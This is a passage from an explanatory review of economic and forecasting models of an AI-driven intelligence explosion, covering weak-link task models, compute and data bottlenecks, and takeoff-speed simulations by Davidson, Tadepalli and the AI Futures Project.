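For private business, Φ is (0.5 percent + 1.43 × 1.7 percent) / 3 percent, or about one. Their exact figure is 0.95. Growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but reaching that rate takes generations because Φ is so close to the threshold. For computers, Φ is about two, but the explosion still takes about 40 years because a shrinking set of human tasks keeps limiting output until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

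The result also depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.5 and nothing else in the formula changed, Φ for private business would be 1.3, and the cautious scenario would explode as well.

If machines can never do some tasks, growth speeds up for decades and then slows again. Suppose people must always do 5 percent of tasks, while machines become infinitely good at the other 95 percent. With σ at 0.3, output rises by a factor of about 3.6 and afterwards grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year. In the slow setting, this future looks the same as the explosive one for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures in the coming decades which of the two was on the way.

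Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers invert matrices at great speed, he writes, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate, and he uses self-driving cars as a guide to the timing, noting that more than twenty years have passed since they raced across the desert in 2005. He also argues that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner. An economy needs every link to work, but an attacker has to break only one, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could already do great damage to the financial system.

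All this is better evidence about the economy than about AI research. In the simulation, companies buy research with ordinary output, so machines take over research exactly as fast as they take over everything else. The tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades include some that aren't needed to train a better model, such as calming a confused patient with dementia at night and rewiring a renovated building.

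### Tadepalli's two conditions

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same kind of task model to AI research alone, with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips for running AI workers. Better AI raises both capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, meaning how much work each chip does on those tasks.

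Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips to run AI equal to 300 more, and σ is 0.5. If AI can do half of the tasks, the company produces as much research as 300 people would without AI. More efficient AI could raise that to 400 at most if it still did only half of the tasks. If the AI instead learns to do three quarters of the tasks, output also reaches 400, because the company can now put every researcher and every chip to full use. Learning more tasks beyond that adds nothing, since the company only has 400 workers' worth of labour. To get past 400, it needs AI that is both more capable and more efficient.

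A software intelligence explosion therefore has two conditions in his model. Let a one percent improvement in AI technology raise the work done per chip by η percent and shrink the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. Progress accelerates by itself only if both

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The first ratio is the returns to research, measured by the cost of running AI rather than training it. The second shows whether the ceiling doubles at least once each time cumulative research effort doubles. Only the second ratio contains σ, and the condition is easier to meet the closer σ is to one.

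Tadepalli estimates the first ratio at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He pools four estimates and finds that the computing needed for a given performance falls about 2.5-fold a year. He then divides that rate by the rate at which research staff grows, about 2.4-fold a year.

The second ratio was harder to estimate because nobody publishes the share of AI research that machines can do. He works it out from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He uses the time skilled people needed for 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that still needed a person. He attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out. The resulting ratio is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

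The central estimates for capability and efficiency both pass, but efficiency passes only narrowly. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both passed in 49 percent of the draws, only capability in 37 percent, and only efficiency in 7 percent. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence.

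The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24 percent. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress explode, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth do. The sources he pools give very different rates. One implies that the computing needed for a given result falls 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only the improvements that help models of every size equally, implies gains of about 9 percent a year.

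A narrow pass would also mean that growth accelerates slowly at first. If the lower ratio is 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate of AI technology by only about 5 percent.

### Why the same equation gives different futures

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints on growth. That suggests the two groups disagree about σ. Jones and Tonetti do use a lower value (0.3) than Tadepalli (0.61). At 99 percent automation, the ceiling is about 720 times with σ at 0.3 and about 134,000 times with σ at 0.61.

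But σ explains little of their disagreement. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning its true value would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty. If he set σ to 0.3, his capability ratio would fall from 3.45 to about 1.9 and still pass. They disagree mainly about how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. The table shows how fast the ceiling grows for each combination of pace and σ.

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Ceiling's growth with σ at 0.3 | Ceiling's growth with σ at 0.61 |
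|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (Jones and Tonetti, US business) | 2.5% a year | 4.5% a year |
| 69% (Tadepalli, AI research) | 5-fold a year | 20-fold a year |

The list of human tasks halves every 41 years at the first pace and every seven months at the second. Changing σ affects the result far less than changing the pace does.

Both could be right about what they measured. Jones and Tonetti looked at everything US businesses did over seven decades, and Tadepalli at tasks that people do on a computer, over about three years. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) accepts the Jones and Tonetti model and disputes only the pace. It predicts that AI and robots will outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires. After that, σ would no longer tie growth to human labour, and the post forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Its one strong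 point is that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of general-purpose AI. Its claim that the trend in software tasks will carry over to physical work is much more of a guess.

Tadepalli's pace is probably too fast even for AI research. His method assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon, but length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard. Deciding what is worth studying, for example, may take an experienced scientist ten minutes and still be among the last things a machine learns to do well. In OpenAI's records of its own research, its models reliably completed only much shorter tasks than benchmarks had implied. METR's tasks are also tidier than most research.

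The estimate has some margin for error, though. If research staff keeps growing at the recent rate, the capability condition holds when the human share of the work halves at least every two years with σ at 0.61, or at least every 14 months with σ at 0.3. So machines could take over AI research at a third of Tadepalli's pace and still meet the condition at his σ of 0.61, but not at 0.3.

Besides leaving out computing power for experiments, his model has two other gaps. In the model, people still do some tasks at every level of technology, so it can't show what happens when machines take over the last one. It also counts an AI with better research judgement than any person only as a more efficient worker at making those judgements, although such an AI might find directions that no number of ordinary researchers would.

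A direct count of tasks would be more useful than any of these inferences. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has already sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI had automated it, but published only the totals. Repeating that count every few months and publishing the ratings would show how fast the human share is shrinking, and whether the tasks still left to people are the ones whose ratings have barely changed.

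## Account for computing power, data and physical experiments

A company that had automated every research task would still need chips to test its ideas, data to train on, and time to build each new model. A shortage of any of these could slow research as much as a task that only people can do.

### Three uses for the same chips

AI companies use computing power for research to train new models, test ideas in experiments, and run the AI systems that do part of the research. If a company has too few chips to run those systems, it has fewer AI researchers, and if it has too few for experiments, untested ideas pile up. If it has too few for training, it may know how to build a better model but need a year to train it.

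Moving chips from other uses to experiments gives a company only a limited increase in research. If a company divides its chips equally among three uses, including experiments and training, it can double its experiments by ending the training of new models, but it can do this only once. Outsiders seldom know how companies divide their chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their computing power.

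### Whether researchers can replace chips

A good researcher can save computing power by designing one decisive experiment instead of ten vague ones. If such savings have no limit, enough AI researchers could make up for a fixed stock of chips. The elasticity of substitution (σ), applied earlier to tasks, also measures how easily researchers can replace computing power.

Whitfill and Wu first consider what σ implies if AI could do everything a human researcher does while the stock of chips stayed fixed. If σ is above one, progress accelerates whenever λ exceeds β, the same test as before. If σ is exactly one, λ is first multiplied by the researchers' share of research effort, so if that share is a third, a third of λ has to exceed β. If σ is below one, the chips cap research effort, and progress accelerates only if each advance makes the next one easier to find. If advances did get easier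 to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They then estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should respond by using far more computing per employee. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

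The baseline version gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, halving the price of computing relative to wages leads a company to use six times as much computing per employee, so computing and researchers substitute easily for each other.

But the baseline treats a unit of computing as equally useful however large the leading models have become. If researchers have to test ideas on models of nearly that size, an experiment can cost more even as each calculation gets cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated σ using the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which they measured by dividing its research computing by its training computing. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

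Neither number deserves much weight. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing, the baseline estimate fell below the threshold, to 0.89. The estimate near zero has a deeper problem, because they had no yearly figures for research computing and assumed it was always a third of training computing at every company. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. It also means that training computing, which they use to help explain research computing, is the same series multiplied by three. That leaves little for prices to explain, which pushes σ towards zero.

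### How much cheaper experiments would help

Innovation can speed up sharply even if σ is below one. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a formula with a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers with no extra chips would improve software about 30 times as fast as today. If σ were 0.5 and the weights were equal, as in the example of coding and judgement, software would improve at most twice as fast as today.

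Even without a ceiling, a fixed supply of chips can keep the feedback from sustaining itself. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used growth in staff and computing at OpenAI to estimate the returns to research (r) at just under one. Their other methods gave central estimates above one. But they also estimated that computing makes up about two thirds of the research input. If σ is one, this cuts every estimate to a third, which puts them all below one.

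These calculations leave out a benefit of better algorithms. If a company learns to train a given model with half the computing power, it can also run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Researchers and experiments then double together, σ no longer matters, and the test is again whether λ exceeds β. This holds only if experiments on older models remain informative. If researchers have to test each idea on a model as good as the newest one, the efficiency gain goes into making that model better, and the number of experiments stays the same.

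Small tests also save computing power. A company that can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size can run a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full-sized run. Whitfill and Wu include this saving in their model and show that it doesn't change the conditions for an explosion if it stays constant, because it then speeds up research by a fixed amount. To keep relieving the shortage of computing power, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

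### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Small tests can also mislead. Forecasters often assume that a method that halves the computing power needed to train a small model will do the same for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000.

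The team took a small modern model, swapped its components for older versions, and measured how much more computing it then needed. Together, the newer components they tested reduced the computing required by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate savings would give a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped.

To find the rest, they compared two designs at several sizes: the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach an easy standard of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of data, which also matters more at large scale, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors account for a gain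 of about 3,360 times.

The factor of 352 relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The experiments also did not cover changes in data or anything invented after 2023. Still, the Transformer's advantage grew with scale within the measured range.

Part of what looks like a stream of discoveries may therefore come from growing budgets. Gundlach and his co-authors give the example of mixture of experts, a design that uses only some parts of a model for each piece of text. They assume it is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any size. Compared with an LSTM, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models appears to become 63 percent more efficient every year, although no model after the first involves a new invention.

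If the supply of chips stopped growing, these gains would stop too. Researchers would also find it harder to discover another method as important as the Transformer, because a method that works very well at large scale may look mediocre in the tests they can run. Estimates of r would have to come down. Suppose efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives an r of one. If half of the efficiency gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from larger budgets, efficiency would have grown only 1.7-fold a year without them, and r would be one half.

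Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this counts against an explosion but thinks the effect is small. Someone who compares today's algorithm with one from ten years ago credits the newer one with all the gains that came from a decade of larger budgets. If budgets quadruple each year, they grow only 1.4-fold in three months, so a comparison with last quarter's algorithm has much less of this error. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months. That is a good defence of companies' own figures, but outsiders often have to rely on comparisons that span years.

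Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive a larger effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, investment in computing also drives algorithmic progress, so if computing power grows half as fast, a time horizon that doubled every four months doubles every eight. Their assumptions rule out a software intelligence explosion, so the result depends on computing investment driving algorithmic progress and isn't evidence that it does.

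Slower growth in computing power also differs from a one-off loss. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing as the last, so giving up a large share of its chips sets a company back less than one might expect. If its computing power quadruples each year, losing half of it sets the company back six months.

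### Kaplan's statement

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives evidence that better AI doesn't always need much larger training runs. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models, such as Mythos, could have used more.

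An independent estimate gives algorithms a smaller lead. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that each year developers need only about one-sixth as much computing to train a model to the same capability. The computing used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year, so on these figures algorithms accounted for a little over half of the combined gain.

Yet Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because finding a better algorithm can take far more computing power than using it. A chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second needs about 28 million hours to perform 10^26, which costs roughly $80 million at $3 an hour. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute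 spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that serves customers, but the rest could pay for a very large number of experiments.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR credited AI with some of the acceleration that came from growth in research computing. In one formula he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If AI quadruples research labour and nothing else changes, progress is 2.1 times as fast. But the company can now test better ideas on each chip, so it has good reason to buy more chips. If it quadruples its research chips as well, progress is four times as fast. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80 percent.

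AI made the extra chips worth buying, so one could still credit them to AI, but the company could not have bought them if the supply had stopped growing. That growing supply may also explain why METR saw no strong bottleneck at Anthropic, because a company that keeps adding chips won't notice how much it depends on them.

### The time needed to retrain

A better training method doesn't help AI researchers until a company has used it to train them. Pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, is the slowest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If pretraining takes three months, the company may not be able to use a method discovered in the first week until the next run, however quickly the AI researchers think.

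If better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of four, the same chips can finish the planned model in about three weeks instead of three months. The company could also keep the three-month schedule and get a much better model, so it has to choose between small, frequent improvements and larger, less frequent ones.

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model without repeating pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures from Kaplan's article for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. OpenAI's o3 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise capability a good deal between pretraining runs, so the generation time may be shorter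 than the time between those runs.

It is less clear how much a delay in pretraining slows progress. When Anthropic postponed its next run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, it continued smaller-scale research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected this research to make up for some but not all of the delay.

### Where the data come from

Gundlach's team traced most past progress to the Transformer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied progress from 2019, after the Transformer's invention, and attributed most of it to data. They combined the published training methods of each year up to 2025 with each year's public datasets, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The tests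 used at most 10^19 operations, so the balance could be different in a run millions of times larger.

AI models need far more data than people do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even 20 trillion is 100,000 times as many. Teaching a model each new skill also takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes. If AI continues to need experts for every field, their supply will limit how fast it can spread to new kinds of work.

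Where a computer can check the answers, AI can make its own practice data, which eases a shortage of data but requires more computing power. Games suit this especially well because a program can play them far faster than people can. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training. AI can't practise running a company this way, because no simulation can compress ten years of business into an afternoon and reliably show how the company did.

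Within AI research, data shortages should therefore slow the automation of judgement more than the automation of coding.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistics on past progress will add little, because people, chips and data all grew at once and researchers cannot separate their effects. They propose controlled experiments instead.

An experiment could measure how much software progress comes from data by training models with different combinations of algorithms and datasets. If better data explain most of the progress, an explosion becomes less likely, because AI researchers who only devise better algorithms would be improving the less important part. Patel and Han have since run a small version of this experiment, and their result suggests that data matter more. This doesn't rule out an explosion, because AI can also do much of the work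 of filtering and writing data.

Another experiment would randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and compare what they discover. If teams with a tenth of the chips find nearly as many useful improvements, computing is a weak constraint and extra AI researchers could achieve a lot without more chips. If they find only a tenth as many, a million AI researchers sharing today's chips would mostly be waiting for results. The trial would be most informative with very unequal budgets, because automated research would change the ratio of researchers to chips far more than any company has so far.

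Scaling tests would check whether methods that succeed in small runs also work in large ones. If most do, companies can search for new methods with small runs and save their chips for the final model. If many fail, or if the best large-scale methods look poor in small tests, researchers need large runs to make discoveries. Gundlach's results suggest a mixture, in which most minor improvements carry over but the most important one shows its full value only at scale.

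Only a few companies have enough chips to test methods at the largest scale, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results secret. Ho and Whitfill also accept that good data won't fix a bad model. In the equation they use, enough researchers can produce almost unlimited progress at once, but in reality even infinitely many researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

### Money, power and local consent

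A software intelligence explosion would by definition run on existing chips, so halting new data centres would not prevent one. Limits on construction matter more if the feedback from AI improving AI software is too weak to sustain itself, because progress then depends on adding chips.

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. The industry already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, so part of that growth came easily from redirecting its factories to AI, which it can do only once.

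Money may run short first. If Anthropic's spending on computing kept quadrupling each year from its present rate of about $40 billion a year, it would pass $2.5 trillion in three years. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) puts OpenAI's four computing contracts at about $710 billion over several years, or 14 times its current annual revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that this revenue barely grew between the end of September and the end of November. OpenAI did not confirm the figures, but said its sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter. Faster economic growth could eventually pay for more chips, but investors would have to lend the money before that growth arrived.

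Getting electricity and permits for data centers takes time even when money is available. A million chips that draw one kilowatt each need a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a power company may need years to build the plant and the lines. Residents can object to the noise, the water use or the effect on their bills, and a local council can refuse a permit. Refusals would slow the growth of total computing power if they happened in many places at once, since a project refused in only one place can move elsewhere.

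### Minimum times outside software

In medicine, agriculture and engineering, part of the time research takes depends on physical processes. Money can shorten some of the waiting, for example by paying for a larger trial. Suppose a trial needs 200 heart attacks among its patients to show whether a drug prevents them, and 1 percent of patients have one each year. The trial takes two years with 10,000 patients and six months with 40,000. But if the drug has a side effect that appears only after three years of use, adding patients won't reveal it sooner.

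Construction and field tests have similar limits. A company can build ten laboratories at once, but the foundations of each have to set before the walls can go up. A plant breeder can fit two growing seasons into a year by planting in both hemispheres, but still needs a dry season to find out whether a new wheat survives drought in the field.

As with drug candidates, better predictions can reduce the number of physical tests. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #222* reports that Google DeepMind's CellGemma predicts how a human cell's genes respond to a drug, and that researchers can run more than a million of these virtual experiments on a single workstation before starting laboratory work. Laboratories still have to check the predictions, because simple averages outperformed early models of this kind on benchmarks. Needing fewer tests also saves time when they have to be done one after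 another. A breeder who needs two annual field tests instead of six finishes four years sooner.

A minimum duration for experiments delays discoveries but doesn't necessarily reduce how many are made. If AI lets companies start ten times as many two-year trials, the number finishing each year stays the same for two years and then rises tenfold, as long as there are enough patients and doctors. A minimum duration slows a feedback loop much more, because each round has to finish before the next can begin. If every improvement needs a two-year test before anyone can build on it, five rounds take ten years even if the thinking takes no time. If the test is a software experiment that takes a day, about 3,650 rounds fit into ten years.

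## Work out how fast progress would speed up

Once machines do all the research, progress accelerates by itself if λ exceeds β. The size of the gap determines whether people would notice the acceleration within months or only after several years.

### From the threshold to a timetable

Suppose AI software running on a fixed stock of chips takes six months to double in efficiency for the first time. Each later doubling then takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

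| λ − β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for the first ten doublings | Length of the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.41 | 37 years | 16 years |
| −0.1 | 1.07 | 7 years | 1 year |
| 0 | 1 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 3.7 years | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.7 years | 6 days |

At 0.1, progress accelerates by itself, but the doubling time halves only after ten doublings. For the first year or two, this case would be hard to tell from −0.1, where progress is slowing down. At 0.5, an infinite series of doublings fits into about 20 months, including the six months for the first.

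The returns to research (r) alone don't determine which row applies. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and the gap is 0.5. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is also 2, but the gap is 0.1 and the infinite series takes seven and a half years. A forecaster can therefore use estimates of r from past growth rates to judge whether progress would speed up, but to judge how quickly, they also need to know how much researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

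Ord uses r for the exponent on existing technology, 1+λ−β, rather than for the returns to research. Both quantities have their threshold at one, but otherwise their values differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the returns to research are 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

The length of the first doubling matters as much as the gap. If automation cuts it from six months to three weeks, all the times in the table shrink about eightfold. Ten doublings then take less than a year even at −0.1, where the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Innovation could therefore speed up sharply when machines take over and slow down from then on.

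### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden model both effects in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The stock of chips then stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe.

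The result depends mainly on three quantities. The first is the initial speed-up. In Davidson and Houlden's simple model, research output rises with the square root of thinking speed because experiments still need chips, so thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less, by a factor of 2.8, because they duplicate some work. Together, the two changes give the company 900 times as much thinking and make software progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers implied factors from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

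For the next quantity, r, they use a median of 1.2. The last quantity is how far software can improve before it reaches its limit. They assume that r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below one a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress slows from there.

With every input at its median, most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump. Software progress becomes eight times as fast, which makes overall progress four times as fast, because they assume that growth in computing power used to supply half of overall progress. The feedback adds little. After allowing for the fixed stock of chips, their equivalent of λ−β is only 0.05, so the doubling time would halve after twenty doublings if r stayed constant. Since r falls, the pace peaks perhaps a quarter above its starting level within the first six months and then declines. Acceleration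 matters more at higher values of r. When r is 2.5, close to the median among their accelerating cases, the pace doubles about every five doublings of software.

They then ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges.

| Amount of progress at the recent overall pace | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
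| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and another three between ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3. Davidson and Houlden don't put much faith in the exact numbers, but they conclude more broadly that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as in the recent past, and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times without a fundamentally new approach to AI. Others have held more extreme views. Bostrom thought AI might go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten.

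The simulation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between researchers and computing power. If chips are harder to replace than that, 900 times as much thinking would achieve less, so the first jump would be smaller and the later feedback weaker. On the other hand, a real company would probably keep buying chips.

### How far software could improve

Ten years of progress can happen in one only if software has that much room to improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate this room by comparing AI training with human learning. The human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations during a lifetime of learning, and they assume that training the first AI able to automate all AI research takes about 10^28. Training could then become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the efficiency of human learning.

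They expect further gains beyond that point because people learn under tight constraints. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of information in thirty years. That is far too little data for a model that large, according to the rules of thumb for training AI. A smaller model given more data might match the brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computing. Better teaching material would add further gains, as would learning methods that biological brains can't use. In total, they estimate that 6 to 16 factors of ten remain. They count this as 6 to 16 years of progress because better software and more computing have together recently produced about a tenfold gain each year.

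They acknowledge that most of this distance is a guess. The largest measured gain they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2. If software could improve only a thousandfold after full automation, the explosion would produce at most three years of progress, however strong the feedback was.

### How partial automation spreads the speed-up

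A simulation that begins at full automation exaggerates the first jump in the speed of progress. Anthropic's progress has already roughly doubled in speed while people still do part of the research, and full automation can't produce that increase again. Weaker AI systems will also have found many of the easier improvements by the time machines do all the research.

Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which AI's contribution grows over five years, from a boost of 10 percent to its maximum. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose to 32 percent. They think it rose because this version starts earlier, when r is higher and the limits are further away, so the rise isn't evidence that gradual automation makes an explosion bigger. But it shows that years of partial automation can end in very rapid progress.

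Davidson's 2023 model, which he summarised in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, centres on partial automation. It tracks effective compute, meaning physical computing power multiplied by the quality of the software. In an example from Open Philanthropy, which published the full report, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Davidson estimated how much effective compute must increase to go from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Dividing this increase by the average speed at which effective compute grows gives the approximate length of the takeoff.

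Suppose the distance is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute was growing tenfold a year before AI began to help. Crossing it would take four years at that rate. If AI takes over more of the research along the way, the four tenfold gains might take 12, 8, 5 and 2 months, or 27 months in total. Progress at the end is six times as fast as at the start, but it doesn't jump in any single month. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* contrasts this path with a sudden takeoff, in which AI stays far below human level until someone finds one crucial insight. Davidson's model can't produce a sudden takeoff because it assumes that companies reach AGI by improving and scaling up existing methods.

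A gradual takeoff can still be short. Davidson gave an even chance of a takeoff under three years, assuming a median of 10^36 operations to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. If training needed only about 10^31 operations, he put the chance of a takeoff under three years at about 70 percent, and of one under a year at 40 percent. He also expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year unless people chose to slow down.

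### The AI Futures Project's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 model follows the share of tasks that AI can do. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gives more weight to how good AI is at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results, a skill the group calls research taste. In the model, AI first replaces all of a company's programmers, then matches its best researcher's taste, and then improves itself without people.

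Better coding soon stops helping much in this model because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The speed of the last stage therefore depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case it doesn't, so if taste alone improved, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20 percent longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations.

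That was a large change from the group's earlier work. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gave a median of about one year between a superhuman coder and superintelligence, assuming no growth in training compute. Each doubling in its model took about 70 percent as long as the last. Only 17 percent of simulations in the newer model speed up at least that quickly. However, the newer model includes growth in computing power, so AI can still reach superintelligence when the software feedback fades. With Lifland's inputs, the newer model gave a 26 percent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43 percent chance within three. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because AI might also speed up chip production and the rest of the economy.

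In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead corrected an important omission in their model, as they explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Until then, their simulated company benefited from better software without first training a model with it. Adding the training run made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspected that the model still left out other delays, so in his own forecast he gave a 25 percent chance that such a delay would make the step from automated coding to expert-level AI take at least six months.

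The group now forecasts much faster progress. METR's report on Anthropic, published in November, implied that AI had made progress there about 1.7 times as fast. Even the group's most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) kept only the simulations that matched this figure, and got a median date of February 2027 for AI that makes all human researchers obsolete. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

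February 2027 deserves less weight than the later dates because it comes from the few simulations that happened to fit an event the model had made very unlikely. Since that event happened anyway, the model may be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues haven't yet worked out why it missed the event. The 1.7 figure also relies on METR's guess that AI caused 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI caused only half, it has made progress 1.3 times as fast, which would have been much less surprising given the group's August forecasts.

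In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly shift the forecast dates. He puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 a little below one half.

A variant of the model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) shows how much the timing depends on taste. It separates two kinds of judgement. One is knowing whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which a company can check. The other is knowing whether the measured result reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If both improve at the rate in the AI Futures model, AI surpasses top experts in June 2027. If the second improves a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, but it is plausible because discoveries have come first in fields where results are easy to check.

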